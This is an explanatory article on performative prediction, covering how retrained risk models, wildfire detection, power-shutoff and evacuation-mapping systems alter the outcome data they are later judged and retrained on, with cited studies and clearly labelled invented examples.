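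*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same cycle in a model of medical risk scores. Doctors see a patient's score and treat high-risk patients more intensively, then analysts fit a new score to the results and replace the old one. If more treatment always lowers the risk, exactly one score matches the risk that remains after doctors act on it. Whether repeated replacement reaches that score depends on how steeply the risk falls as the score rises. When the slope at the correct score is −1 or steeper, the scores end up alternating between two values, unless they start at the correct one. The canyon town's slopes are −0.8 in the gradual version and −1.6 in the sharp one.

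Flu vaccination illustrates the danger. A risk assessment in an unvaccinated population leads to widespread vaccination, after which flu looks much less dangerous. A new assessment fitted to those later records could make vaccination seem unnecessary.

Developers rarely have to discard all their old data, and they can avoid the cycle by moving the model only part of the way towards the new data each time. Perdomo and colleagues analyse one such method, repeated gradient descent, and prove that it also converges to the stable point if the data respond weakly enough to the model. That guarantee doesn't cover the sharply reacting town, but smaller steps help there too. If officials moved the forecast halfway towards the latest observed share each season, they would publish 10%, 6%, 4% and then about 3.8%, where the forecast would stay. Deaths would still occur on 3.8% of days, nearly twice as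 many as if officials had kept publishing 5%.

### Why the stable forecast is not the best one

The gradual version of the town shows how large the error of a stable forecast can be even when retraining converges. If the true risk is r and the published risk is p, the expected squared error is r(1 − r) + (r − p)². The first term is the unpredictability of the event, and the second is the error in the forecast.

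| Published risk (invented numbers) | True risk | Unpredictability | Forecast error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6% (stable) | 5.6% | 0.0525 | 0 | 0.0525 |
| 10% (optimal) | 2% | 0.0196 | 0.0064 | 0.0260 |

The optimal forecast has half the total error of the stable one, because it makes deaths rarer and so easier to predict.

Retraining cannot produce the 10% forecast, because its advantage appears only after officials publish it and people respond. On the records collected while officials publish 5.6%, a 10% forecast would have an error of 0.0544, slightly worse than the current model's. The review *Performative Prediction* describes two ways to lower performative risk: learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means changing the data so that errors are smaller. In the town, switching from 5.6% to 10% raises the error by about 0.002 through worse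 fit and lowers it by about 0.028 through steering.

Because retraining ignores how a new forecast would change people's behavior, it also leads developers away from the optimal forecast if they start there. When officials publish a forecast of 10%, deaths occur on 2% of days. Judging by the records, publishing 2% would cut the error from 0.026 to 0.0196. But once officials publish 2%, most people stay, and the error rises to 0.081.

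The review compares stable points to echo chambers, because the data a stable model produces are never evidence against it. This also makes stability much easier to check than optimality. Developers can test for stability with data from one deployment, but to confirm that a model is optimal they would need to know what data every other model would have produced.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that if the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the record, every stable model lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one. This limit is useful when the data barely react to the model. In the canyon town, L is 1, ε is 0.8 and γ is 2, so the limit is 80 percentage points, though the stable and optimal forecasts are only 4.4 points apart.

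Perdomo's calibrated forecaster that hovers around 50% is stable but has the highest possible performative risk. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that repeated retraining can lead to such a worst case even when the loss is strongly convex. In an invented example of a self-fulfilling forecast, the chance that petrol stations run dry is 10% if the published chance is 0%, and rises steadily to 90% if the published chance is 100%. Retraining settles at 50%, where the squared error is 0.25, the highest of any forecast. Publishing either 0% or 100% would reduce it to 0.10.

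### Warned zones that look safe

A practical model would use features such as location to estimate risk for each place, and retraining can then reverse how it ranks them. Suppose the canyon town shares a model with a village on open ground (all numbers are invented). On a high-danger day, the risk of a death in the canyon is 10% if people stay and 2% if they leave. In the village it is 4%, too low for officials to order an evacuation. The first model, trained on years without warnings, correctly ranks the canyon as more dangerous. Throughout the next season, officials order the canyon to evacuate on high-danger days, and everyone obeys. The new records show deaths on 2% of high-danger days in the canyon and 4% in the village.

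A model retrained on those records rates the canyon as safer. If the county has enough buses and staff for only one evacuation, it will send them to the village, and the risk in the canyon will return to 10%.

The retrained figure for the canyon correctly describes what happens when officials evacuate it, but using that figure to decide whether an evacuation is necessary is a mistake. Liley and colleagues formalize this distinction with two scores. The first estimates a patient's risk given the patient's features. The second estimates the risk given those features and the fact that doctors have seen the first score and acted on it. Once every doctor sees the first score, the original risk becomes counterfactual, because no new record shows what would have happened without the score.

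Routine monitoring may miss the problem because developers often watch for changes in a model's inputs. In this example, the wind, vegetation and roads are the same as before, and only their relationship to deaths has changed. Fybish and Susnjak (2025) call this concept shift in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, their survey of 84 works on predictions that influence outcomes. They contrast this with covariate shift, in which the inputs change but the relationship stays the same, as when a triage system changes which patients come to a hospital.

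Better statistical methods do not necessarily help either. Liley and colleagues give a counterexample in which analysts improve their fitting method with every update, yet the scores perform worse in use. They point out that an organisation could then reject a genuinely better update.

Medical researchers have warned about this problem in prognostic models, which forecast what will happen to a patient. In 2019, Lenert, Matheny and Walsh wrote that the more effective a model and the treatment it prompts are, the faster the model appears to degrade, and that refitting it may not be the best response.

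A simulation study gives some idea of how large the damage could be. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), researchers used data from 130,000 critical care admissions to simulate hospitals acting on predictions of death or acute kidney injury. They fixed the mortality model's sensitivity, the share of patients who died that it correctly flagged, at 90%, and measured its specificity, the share of survivors it correctly left unflagged. HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting* reports that specificity fell by 9% to 39% after a single retraining. In another scenario, developers built a mortality model after the hospital had begun using a kidney injury model, and the mortality model's specificity fell by 8% to 15%. A county could have the same problem if it bought a new casualty model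 from a different supplier, because the old model's warnings would still have shaped the records. The study used real patient data but simulated the effects of the predictions, so its figures show what could happen rather than what any hospital observed.

The developers of SPARRA, a national system in Scotland that estimates a person's risk of an emergency hospital admission within a year, have had to deal with this problem. Family doctors have been able to see scores from its third version since about 2012. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) describe the fourth version in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*. They trained it on records of about 4.8 million residents from 2013 to 2018. They warned that if doctors had already been helping people whom the third version scored as high-risk, the fourth could underestimate those people's risk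 and divert care from them. As a precaution, they suggested showing doctors the higher of the two scores.

### What emergencies lack

Theorists have since relaxed many of the original assumptions. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) surveys results for several organisations deploying models at once, for populations that adapt gradually, and for losses that are not convex. The 2020 theorem measures sensitivity by comparing the models' parameters, which residents never see. Some newer versions compare the models' outputs instead, which suits public warnings better. They also require the loss to be convex only in those outputs, a condition that neural networks can meet much more easily.

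The remaining assumptions are still hard to meet in an emergency. The basic theorem treats D(θ) as fully known after each deployment, but an agency sees only a sample. If the canyon town has 100 high-danger days in a season and a true risk of 5.6%, anywhere from one to ten deadly days would be normal. Retraining carries that chance variation into the next forecast, and so into the next season's evacuations and deaths. The forecasts would never settle, and would typically miss 5.6% by about three percentage points.

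Perdomo and colleagues' version of the theorem for limited samples requires ε to be below γ/(2β), half the original limit. The gradual canyon town, with its response of 0.8, meets the original condition but not this one. The number of records the theorem requires also grows very quickly with the number of quantities in each record. With ten quantities, halving the permitted distance from the stable model multiplies the number of records required by about a thousand. Wildfire deaths are far too rare to provide that many records.

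Sudden jumps in the response are another obstacle. If everyone leaves when the forecast is 5% or higher and nobody leaves below 5%, no finite ε describes the town, because a tiny change in the forecast can produce a large change in the data. Evacuation orders create such jumps by design, since officials turn a continuous risk estimate into a yes-or-no decision.

Perdomo's calibrated forecasts work despite such jumps, but not when outcomes depend on what other people were told. Kehrenberg and colleagues give the example of car navigation, where a driver's travel time depends on which routes the system recommended to everyone else. An evacuation has the same problem if all the residents of a canyon share one road out.

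Retraining also takes time. The gradual town needed ten retrainings to come within half a point of its stable forecast, which would mean ten fire seasons. The review *Performative Prediction* describes a trade-off between updating a deployed model after every new record and collecting many records before each update. Waiting reduces the number of deployments but requires more data in total, and an emergency agency can make few deployments and has little data. Kehrenberg and colleagues conclude that repeated retraining is practical only when developers can easily draw samples from a simulation. If people adapt slowly and developers have to rely on real data, finding a good model may take impractically long, and Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no solution. They also know of no dataset that records how a real population responded to a series of different models. Most experiments add an invented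 reaction to an existing dataset, often one about credit scores.

Over ten seasons the town would also change. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) extends the theorem to cases where a share α of the data comes from a source that may change over time but that the model does not affect. The factor by which retraining shrinks the distance to the stable model becomes (1 − α)εβ/γ, so retraining can converge even when people react quite sharply. But the stable model now moves whenever the outside source changes. If a drought raised the canyon town's risk by four percentage points (an invented figure) at every level of evacuation, the stable forecast in the gradual version would rise from 5.6% to 7.8%, and retraining would have to converge again.

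A larger α makes retraining steadier by reducing the forecasts' effect on outcomes. Suppose that in the sharply reacting town the forecast fails to reach anyone on half of the high-danger days (another invented figure). The cycle between 2% and 6.8% disappears, and retraining settles at 6% after one season. Deaths then occur on 6% of days, up from an average of 4.4% while the forecasts were swinging.

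## Which wildfire predictions alter the fire, or the record of it?

In the canyon town, the forecast changed only how many people left. But fire crews and power companies also act on forecasts, and their actions can change the fire itself. The gaps in the data depend on what the model predicts and who acts on the prediction.

| Prediction | What the model outputs | What people do | What the data then lack |
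|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Probable smoke at a location | Crews put the fire out early | The size it would have reached |
| Ignition | The chance that a power line starts a fire | The utility cuts the power | The fires that the line would have started |
| Spread | The land that will burn next | Crews defend some of that land | What would have burned undefended |
| Evacuation map | The zones to clear | Residents leave, and crews may use the same map | Deaths, and fire on land that crews saved |

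### Cameras that find fires while they are small

California's camera network, ALERTCalifornia, detects smoke that is already in the air. The software sends firefighters an estimated location and a percentage of certainty, according to UC San Diego's *ALERTCalifornia and CAL FIRE's Fire Detection AI Program*. Trained staff check the images, and crews go out if they confirm a fire. On 11 September 2023, the software flagged a possible fire near Grass Valley at 5:19 a.m. The first emergency call came 42 minutes later, when firefighters were already at the scene. They kept the fire to less than a quarter of an acre.

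A crew that responds quickly to a correct alarm of this kind still finds a fire, so the agency can score the detector in the usual way. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Can AI fight wildfires* (2023), the software flagged 128 incidents before any emergency call in about its first two months, and firefighters confirmed 77 of them as fires. If the other 51 were not fires, the false alarm ratio for these early alarms was about 40%.

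But nobody knows how far the Grass Valley fire, which was near homes, would have spread without the alarm, just as nobody knows this for the Colorado fire that crews held to 3 acres. After a similar night fire near Mount Laguna, fire captain Kris Yeary told Fonsegrives (2023), in *California firefighters use AI to battle wildfires*, that it "could have gotten much bigger" without the AI. That is plausible, but it is one experienced firefighter's estimate of what would have happened. Neal Driscoll, who directs the network, told reporters that year that the sample was too small to draw conclusions, according to The Express Tribune.

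The time between the alarm and the first emergency call is easier to measure. Microsoft, which helped to improve the software, gives a best case of two and a half hours. But this time can be measured only if somebody eventually calls, and a crew that puts out a fire before anyone sees it prevents that call. Nobody reported a fire that the cameras detected on a remote ranch in San Luis Obispo County, according to Government Technology's *AI Cameras Detected, Called in Fire Alert Before 911*. Nobody reported a fire in Black Star Canyon in December 2024 either, which crews held to less than a quarter of an acre. Gov1's *Calif. FD receives first wildfire notification from AI-detection camera* attributes the lack of calls to how few people pass there at night. An average of lead times would leave out both fires, although cameras may help most in remote places.

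Small fires can skew other models' predictions too. *Mesogeos* (2023), a dataset for predicting fire danger around the Mediterranean, uses each fire's final burned area but has no information about firefighting. Its documentation acknowledges that a fire might have grown larger, indicating higher danger, if nobody had fought it. A model trained on burned area could rate a hillside as safe because cameras there help crews stop every fire early.

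### Power cuts that prevent the predicted fire

A live power line can start a fire when wind breaks its equipment or throws a branch onto it. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), a large Californian utility, estimates this risk for each place and hour. PG&E's *Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Report to the California Public Utilities Commission* (2026) gives the calculation:

P(ignition) = P(outage) × P(ignition, given an outage)

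PG&E estimates each term with a machine learning model. It trains the first model on every hour since 2008, including more than 650,000 unplanned outages, and the second on outages since 2015. It then combines the result with the probability that a fire would become catastrophic. If the weather is dry and windy enough and the risk passes one of several thresholds, the officer in charge may cut the power, which prevents the line from starting the predicted fire.

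The effect on the next model depends on how developers treat the hours without power. Suppose the line into the canyon town faces 100 windy days (all numbers are invented). On the 20 windiest, the chance of a fault is 30%, and on the other 80 it is 5%. With the power always on, the record would include about six faults on the windiest days and four on the rest. If the utility cuts the power on the 20 windiest days, only the four remain. A model trained on all 100 days would then associate the strongest winds with no faults. Leaving out the 20 days would avoid that error, but the model would have no examples of the most dangerous weather.

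PG&E gives recent years more weight in its models to reflect improvements such as tree trimming. But Californian utilities have used shutoffs widely only since 2019, so the extra weight falls on the years that shutoffs affected most. The ignition model also has an input for whether PG&E had turned on safety settings that cut the power quickly after a fault. Including an intervention as an input helps a model separate its effect from that of the weather, provided that the company does not always intervene in the same conditions.

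### What broken lines can show

Wind breaks equipment whether or not the line is live, so a forecast of wind damage can still be checked after a shutoff. Utilities patrol the lines before they restore power, and California's regulator, the CPUC, requires them to report what they find. Under its *Template for Public Safety Power Shutoff (PSPS) Post-Event and Lessons Learned Report* (2026), the report should include the type and location of all damage, and any condition that might have caused damage, an electrical arc or a fire if the power had stayed on. After cutting off 4,583 customers in 15 counties on 17 and 18 May 2026, PG&E found three cases of damage and one such condition.

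In the canyon example, patrols might find damage on six of the 20 windiest days. Adding those cases to the record would correct the model's estimate of outages, but not its estimate of how often an outage starts a fire, because some of the damage would never have started one. In August 2021, PG&E gave a preliminary count of at least ten cases after a shutoff and judged that at least four could have started a fire. Other dangers leave no trace, as when a branch touches a line and blows away. Southern California Edison cut off power to five customers in July 2025, and SCE (2025) lists no damage or dangerous conditions, but the shutoff may still have been necessary.

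PG&E estimates the fires avoided by a power shutoff by simulating how fire would have spread from the places where patrols found problems. PG&E's *Why We Do PSPS* describes a 2019 shutoff that affected nearly a million customers. Patrols then found more than 400 problems, and the simulated fires covered more than 3 million acres. The area that would actually have burned depends on how many of those places would have caught fire and how soon crews would have arrived.

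Technosylva, whose software produces these simulations, also supplies the spread forecasts PG&E uses to decide whether to cut the power. If the software overestimates how fast fires spread, it will overestimate both the need for a shutoff and the benefit of having done it. The simulated benefit therefore cannot confirm the original forecast.

California's regulator also hired Technosylva to analyse the October 2019 shutoffs. In a cover letter to Technosylva's *PSPS 2019 Event Wildfire Risk Analysis* (2021), the regulator says its safety staff did not independently validate the findings. A second report under the same title, on a shutoff later that month, does not assess the harm caused by the outage. Technosylva recommends analysing that harm separately, since a full account of a shutoff has to compare it with the wildfire risk.

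### Learning when to cut the power

Operators can also switch lines so that less electricity flows through dangerous areas. *Reinforcement Learning for Public Safety Power Shutoffs Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Raut, Zhao and Moreira, 2026) studies how to make that choice. Uncertainty is decision-dependent when the operator's decisions change the probabilities the operator is planning for. Here, sending more power through a line heats it, which makes a failure more likely.

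Raut and colleagues simulate a local grid for 24 hours. At each step, the operator sees which lines still work, which switches are closed and how much power customers need, then chooses a new switch setting. Power flows through the grid accordingly, and each line fails with a probability that depends on its flow. A failed line stays out for the rest of the day. Earlier methods assumed that this probability rises steadily with the flow. Raut and colleagues assume a sudden jump instead:

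failure probability = γ if the flow is at most τF, and γ + βF if it is higher

Here F is the line's capacity, γ is its baseline risk, τ is the fraction of capacity at which the risk jumps, and βF is the size of the jump.

Raut and colleagues train a neural network to control the switches, using proximal policy optimisation, a form of reinforcement learning. The network tries out settings over 10,000 simulated days, and after each day the algorithm makes the choices that led to lower costs slightly more likely. The researchers compare the trained network with two fixed settings from an earlier optimisation method, one that assumes a steady rise in risk and one that ignores the effect of flow. The test grids have 54 and 138 buses, the points where lines meet.

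| Simulated test | Result per day | Trained network | Fixed setting, steady rise | Fixed setting, flow ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 54 buses, risk jumps at 50% of capacity | Cost | $1,710 | $1,896 | $6,069 |
| | Line failures | 0.28 | 0.27 | 1.38 |
| 138 buses, risk jumps at 10% of capacity | Cost | $327,615 | $396,996 | $1,136,818 |
| | Line failures | 0.20 | 1.14 | 11.06 |

In the smaller grid, the network saved money by switching less often than the steady-rise method, which overestimated the danger of moderate flows. The network did not reduce failures, and its costs varied much more from day to day. In the larger grid, which represented an extreme fire with failure probabilities of up to 90%, the network deliberately cut off four points of demand. This kept nearly all power out of the fire area and prevented most failures.

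The comparison favours the network because Raut and colleagues trained and tested it on the same assumed jump, while the other methods' settings were based on a different curve and could not change during the day. The model's costs cover energy, switching and unmet demand, but not burned land or houses, so a failure matters in the model only because customers lose power.

A real utility would also have to find out where the risk jumps. Raut and colleagues suggest learning the curve from past outages, but those records will contain few of the cases needed to locate the jump, because shutoffs keep heavily loaded lines from running in the worst weather.

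### Fire perimeters that include firefighting

Developers usually train spread models on perimeters, the recorded outlines of burned areas. These outlines show where a fire went while firefighters were working to stop it. A model that reproduces them predicts how far a fire will spread if firefighters respond as they usually do. It can therefore predict little spread for a dangerous fire of a kind that crews normally contain.

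In *Neural-Parameterized Cellular Automata for Wildfire Spread* (2026), Zhenirovskyy, Matei and colleagues forecast fires with a model that divides the land into cells. A neural network uses terrain, vegetation and wind to set how easily fire passes between neighbouring cells. They fitted the model to the first ten days of six large fires in California and Oregon, then forecast the next ten. The model has no separate term for firefighting, so the number that represents vegetation partly reflects firefighting too. If crews stopped a fire in a patch of forest, the fitted model may treat the trees there as less flammable than they are.

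One of the six fires, the Buck fire of 2017, burned in a protected wilderness, where crews used light tactics without heavy machinery. Crews fought the other five much more actively. For Buck, the model's precision (the share of cells predicted to burn that did burn) fell from about 85% to 35% by day 20. Zhenirovskyy and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in how crews managed this fire.

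The model predicted too much spread, which is surprising because training on heavily fought fires would be expected to make it predict too little when crews do less. Crews on large fires also burn land deliberately to deprive the main fire of fuel, and the recorded perimeter includes this land, so firefighting can make a recorded fire larger as well as smaller. This may explain the error, but Buck alone is not enough to tell which effect mattered, or whether the cause was something else.

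Using a spread model to estimate what extra firefighting would achieve is also risky. *FireGraphNet* (2026) adds simulated barriers to a trained model. On the 2018 Camp fire, 25 barriers placed with the model's guidance reduced the predicted spread far more than 25 placed at random. On another fire, however, random barriers increased the predicted spread, which real barriers would be unlikely to do. The study therefore presents its figures as properties of the trained model, not as estimates of the effect of real firefighting.

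### Forecasting a fire for each number of crews

Commanders send more crews to more dangerous fires, so a simple comparison can make crews look harmful. In *Predictive and Prescriptive AI toward Optimizing Wildfire Suppression*, Boussioux, Jacquillat and colleagues (2026) applied ordinary regression to 8,336 daily records of US wildfires between 2015 and 2024 and found that more crews were associated with faster fire growth.

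To correct for this, they use a method called double machine learning:

1. Predict the fire's growth by the next day from its size, recent growth, weather, terrain and other features, leaving out the number of crews.
2. Predict the number of crews from the same features.
3. Subtract each prediction from the actual figure, then fit a model of how the leftover growth depends on the leftover crews.

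The last step in effect compares fires that looked alike but received different numbers of crews. The forecast for any number of crews x is then

forecast growth = expected growth + effect of (x − expected crews)

Suppose that a fire near the canyon town would typically receive four crews and grow by 300 acres, and that two extra crews would reduce that growth by 60 acres (these numbers are invented). The forecast is then 300 acres with four crews and 240 with six. As with the town's two-part forecast, forecasters can use the next day's record to check only the figure for the number of crews that commanders sent.

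The estimated effect of crews depends partly on choices Boussioux and colleagues made. They did not allow extra crews to increase a fire's predicted growth. When they averaged the estimates from four models, they left out zeros, because some models ignored the number of crews. Before fitting the models, they removed days without growth and ended each fire's record at the first such day, since many of these entries were ambiguous. Crews had probably stopped the fire on some of those days, so this step may have removed some of the crews' clearest successes.

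The method also assumes that the data include every important factor that affects both the decision to send crews and the fire's growth. If a commander sent crews because someone on the ground reported a wind shift that was missing from the weather data, the crews would again look less effective than they were.

Boussioux and colleagues then used the forecasts to plan where crews should go in the summers of 2023 and 2024. By the model's estimate, plans that kept crews within their usual regions would have saved about 332,000 acres compared with sending no crews, roughly twice the saving from sending crews to the nearest fires. But this estimate came from the same model that guided the plans, and that model explained only about 29% of the variation in daily growth on fires from those two years. No fire agency has yet tested the plans in the field.

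### Evacuation maps with a limit on missed fire

An evacuation map can leave out land that later burns, or include so much land that unnecessary departures block the roads. Dayan (2026) tries to limit the first error in *Conformal Risk Control for Safety-Critical Wildfire Evacuation Mapping*. The study uses 18,545 samples from a dataset of US wildfires. Each sample is a 64-by-64-pixel grid of weather, terrain, vegetation, population and the current fire.

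Dayan trained three models on 70% of the samples to estimate each pixel's chance of burning the next day. LightGBM, a method based on decision trees, processes each pixel separately. A U-Net, a neural network for images, also uses the surrounding pixels, and the third model adds a network that passes information between neighbours. Only about 5% of pixels burned, so the models gave many burning pixels a low probability. A map of only the pixels with a probability of at least 50% missed much of the fire.

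Conformal risk control uses separate calibration data to choose a better cut-off. It takes the m calibration pixels that burned and ranks them from lowest to highest predicted probability. The cut-off is the probability of pixel number 0.05 × (m + 1), rounded up. With 999 burned pixels (an invented number), this is the 50th, so 49 of them, or 4.9%, fall below the cut-off. If new data are of the same kind, the map should miss no more than 5% of burned pixels on average, even if the model is poor.

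| Model | Burned pixels caught, 50% cut-off | Burned pixels caught, calibrated cut-off | Share of map flagged, calibrated cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 7.2% | 94.1% | 62.6% |
| U-Net | 39.0% | 94.7% | 14.9% |
| U-Net with graph network | 71.5% | 94.8% | 15.1% |

Calibration makes a large difference, and the better models achieve similar coverage with much smaller zones. Dayan describes the coverage as guaranteed to be at least 95%, but all three models fell slightly short on the test data. The guarantee applies to an average, so coverage can fall slightly below 95% in a single test and further below it for individual fires. In one of Dayan's example images, the map covered only 83% of the burned pixels.

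Dayan also tried dividing the map into three zones: safe, monitor and evacuate. People would review the monitor zone before deciding what to do. The calculation gave a missed fire pixel five times the weight of a false alarm, but so few pixels burned that false alarms still dominated the total. This pushed the lower cut-off to zero, so no pixel qualified as safe. With the U-Net, about 5% of the map fell into the evacuate zone and 95% into the monitor zone. Dayan reports 100% coverage for this version, but any map with no safe zone would achieve that.

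### Does the guarantee survive use of the map?

The 5% limit depends on exchangeability, which means that the order of the calibration cases and new cases carries no information, as if all were drawn at random from one pool. Dayan split the samples at random, which helps to meet this condition in the test, but fires in another year or region may differ. Dayan also points out that pixels in the same image are related, so treating them as separate cases formally breaks the condition even before anyone uses the map. Calibrating on whole images would address that problem but leave far fewer cases.

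If the map only causes residents to leave, the same pixels burn and the guarantee is unaffected. But if crews use the map to decide where to work, they change which pixels burn. Suppose 1,000 pixels around the canyon town would burn under the usual firefighting, and the map flags 950 of them.

| Share of flagged fire that crews prevent (all numbers invented) | Flagged pixels that burn | Unflagged pixels that burn | Share of burned pixels missed |
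|---|---|---|---|
| None | 950 | 50 | 5% |
| Half | 475 | 50 | 9.5% |
| Four-fifths | 190 | 50 | 20.8% |

The map misses the same 50 pixels in every row, and less land burns as crews prevent more of the flagged fire. The share of burned pixels that the map missed still rises above the 5% limit, because pixels that crews save no longer count as fire the map caught. The share would also rise if crews left unflagged land to defend flagged land and more of the unflagged land burned. In that case the map would have done real damage, but a reader couldn't tell from the error rate alone which of these had happened.

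Recalibrating on the new records would restore the 5% figure. In the middle row, the map could then miss at most 26 of the 525 burned pixels, so it would have to flag more land even though the underlying danger had not changed. Crews might spread out over the larger area and change the next set of records, much as in the retraining loop.

Dayan's three-zone method adjusts for changing conditions, but the adjustment would not cover this case. It allows the relative frequency of burned pixels to rise or fall by 10%, whereas in the middle row the number falls by almost half. It also assumes that burned pixels become more or less common without otherwise changing. But crews who follow the map would mainly save pixels that the model had rated as likely to burn, so the pixels that still burned would have lower predicted probabilities than before.

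Even without this feedback, the guarantee applies only to fires fought the way crews already fight them. If crews saved a neighbourhood in the past, the calibration data list its pixels as unburned. Leaving that neighbourhood off the map would not count as a miss, even if the people there would have been in danger had the crews gone elsewhere.

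## What do people do when an alert reaches them, and can a model predict it?

The canyon town's residents have so far followed invented rules, such as all leaving once the published risk reaches 5%. Researchers long relied on surveys to learn how real people respond, but phone location data now let them measure movement within minutes of an alert.

### Phones during the Valparaíso fires

Wildfires that broke out in Chile's Valparaíso region on 2 February 2024 killed 137 people. At 16:45 that day, the national emergency service sent the first evacuation alert to phones, telling people to leave Quebrada Escobares, a sector of the municipality of Villa Alemana. In *Use of mobile phone data to measure behavioral response*, Elejalde, Naushirvanov and colleagues (2025) used records of 580,000 devices from an operator with 28% of the Chilean market to study what followed. They counted the devices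 connected to each phone tower every 15 minutes and compared each count with the one from the same time a week earlier.

Around the time of the alert, connections rose to an average of about 658 per tower, 50% above normal. Within an hour and a half they fell to about 132, which was 80% below the peak and about 70% below normal. The rise began before the alert, probably because people were looking for information and contacting each other. Elejalde and colleagues therefore suggest that the alert confirmed a danger people had already noticed, and was not the only reason they left.

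The timing of the later alerts raises a bigger doubt. The study counts a tower as warned if it stood within 5 km of a place named in any alert. Sixty towers counted as warned on the first day, but the 16:45 alert covered only two of them, and the other 58 were first covered at 18:30 or later. By 18:15, more than three-quarters of the towers in every income group had already lost at least 75% of their usual connections, so most of the drop can't be a response to an alert that named the area. People may have acted on the first alert even though it named somewhere else, or on smoke, news or neighbours packing.

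Connections also fell steeply at towers that no alert ever covered. The study measures the drop with the index (n − b)/(n + b), where n is the number of connected devices and b is the normal number. The index is 0 on an ordinary day and −1 when no devices are connected.

| Income level of the area | Lowest index, unwarned towers | Lowest index, warned towers |
|---|---|---|
| Low | −0.47 (about 64% fewer phones) | −0.87 (about 93% fewer) |
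| Medium | −0.56 (about 72% fewer) | −0.80 (about 89% fewer) |
| High | −0.81 (about 90% fewer) | −0.93 (about 96% fewer) |

Taken literally, these figures mean that most people in large unwarned parts of the region left within a few hours and that most had returned by about midnight, before more evacuation alerts went out the next day. Some people certainly left, but a phone also disappears from the records when its tower loses power, the network is overloaded or fire damages the equipment. A widespread failure followed by gradual repair would produce much the same pattern. Elejalde and colleagues acknowledge these possibilities and warn against treating the index as a count of evacuees. Comparing warned with unwarned towers removes the effect of an outage only if it affected both groups equally, which is doubtful because one group was closer to the fire.

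The income differences are hard to interpret for the same reason. Being in a warned area made a large difference in poorer areas and little in richer ones. Elejalde and colleagues infer that poorer residents depend more on official instructions, while richer residents tend to leave anyway. They used a controlled interrupted time series, which estimates the sudden break in the trend at warned towers and subtracts the break at unwarned ones. In the model, the break comes at 18:00, when alerts had covered only two of the 60 towers. The extra drop at "warned" towers may therefore reflect how people respond to a nearby fire rather than to being told to leave.

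The first alert of the next day, at 10:45, had no visible effect. Elejalde and colleagues see this as a sign of alert fatigue, a drop in response caused by the number of alerts. They also note that their model explained 29% to 43% of the variation in the index on the first day but only about 3% on the second. But any model of this kind will explain little when few people move, whatever the reason. The 10:45 alert newly covered only two towers, and the people most willing to leave may already have gone. Areas that received their first alert on the second day also reacted weakly, so if fatigue was the cause, it must have come from alerts for other areas.

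### Ukraine's air-raid alerts

Chile had one disaster and one first alert, so anything else that happened that afternoon could explain the drop. Ukraine sent thousands of alerts in 2022, which allows a much stronger test. *Public response to government alerts saves lives during Russian invasion of Ukraine* (Van Dijcke, Wright and Polyak, 2023) combined 3,256 air-raid alerts from March to September with location data from 17 million devices, about 60% of the country's smartphones.

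For each alert, the study measured how far devices moved in every minute from ten minutes before it to 30 minutes after. Civilians can't foresee the exact minute of an alert, because it depends on when the military detects aircraft or missiles. On average over thousands of alerts, movement was flat beforehand and jumped immediately afterwards. If people had been reacting to something earlier, such as news of an attack elsewhere, they would have started moving before the alert. The jump measures the response to the whole warning, since sirens and social media carried it at the same time as the phone app.

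The response weakened substantially by the summer. Van Dijcke and colleagues tested several explanations:

- **People had moved to underground shelters nearby.** Phones record altitude, and in the first two months they moved downwards after an alert. By the summer this effect had almost vanished.
- **People were sheltering indoors, behind two walls.** The response fell just as much among devices that were at least 100 metres from home or already travelling.
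- **People had learned that many alerts were false.** The response faded at a similar rate in places with many recent false alarms and places with few.
- **People were worn out by alerts.** Early in the war, time spent under alert made no difference. Later, the response fell further where alerts had taken up more of the previous three weeks.

The last result supports alert fatigue, but it is weaker evidence than the jump, because the minute of an alert is close to random while a region's total time under alert is not. Heavily targeted regions also differ from others in many ways. Perceived danger matters too. Within the same alert region, devices 275 km further from the front line responded about half as strongly. On days when the government also issued a special nationwide warning, the response was about 50% larger than for similar alerts.

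Van Dijcke and colleagues then estimated how many casualties the alerts prevented. In the early months, alerts that produced more movement were followed by fewer casualties. They applied this relationship to the whole period and estimated that 1,617 more civilians would have been killed or injured if nobody had moved after alerts. The estimate is 1,269 if people would have moved as much without alerts as they did in the last period. These numbers equal 45% and 35% of the casualties that occurred, or about 31% and 26% of those that would have occurred without the alerts. If the response had stayed as strong as it was at first, a further 8% to 15% of observed casualties might have been avoided.

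These estimates are less certain than the finding that people moved, because movement wasn't randomly assigned. Attacks that were easier to escape may also have been less deadly for other reasons. But if the estimates are even roughly right, a model trained on the spring's records would predict too few casualties from the same attacks in August, because people were still running for shelter in the spring.

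### How models predict who will leave

Emergency planners would like to know the response before they send an alert. Most evacuation models start with a survey of people who lived through a fire. A common method, logistic regression, turns each person's answers into a probability:

P(leave) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + b × order + c × distance + …))

"Order" is 1 if the person received an evacuation order and 0 otherwise, and "distance" is the distance to the fire. The coefficients a, b, c and so on are fitted to what respondents reported doing. A positive b means that, among people with the same other inputs, those who received an order were more likely to leave.

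Phone-based studies measure departures instead of relying on people's reports. Jiang, Lovreglio and colleagues (2026), in *Wildfire Evacuation Analysis Using Facebook Data*, divided the area around the Palisades and Eaton fires of January 2025 into squares about 2.4 km wide. They defined compliance as how far the number of Facebook users in a square fell below normal between 8 a.m. and 4 p.m. on 8 January, when the fall was greatest. Residents closer to the fires left earlier, and areas that received late or night-time evacuation orders had lower compliance and longer delays.

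This measure of compliance includes everyone who was missing, even people who left before any order or would have left without one. Another problem is that the study's departure curves add up the number of people missing in each period, so someone who leaves early and stays away is counted again in every later period. In a hypothetical case where 100 people all left in the first of four periods and stayed away, the curve would show 25% gone after the first period, 50% after the second and 100% only after the fourth.

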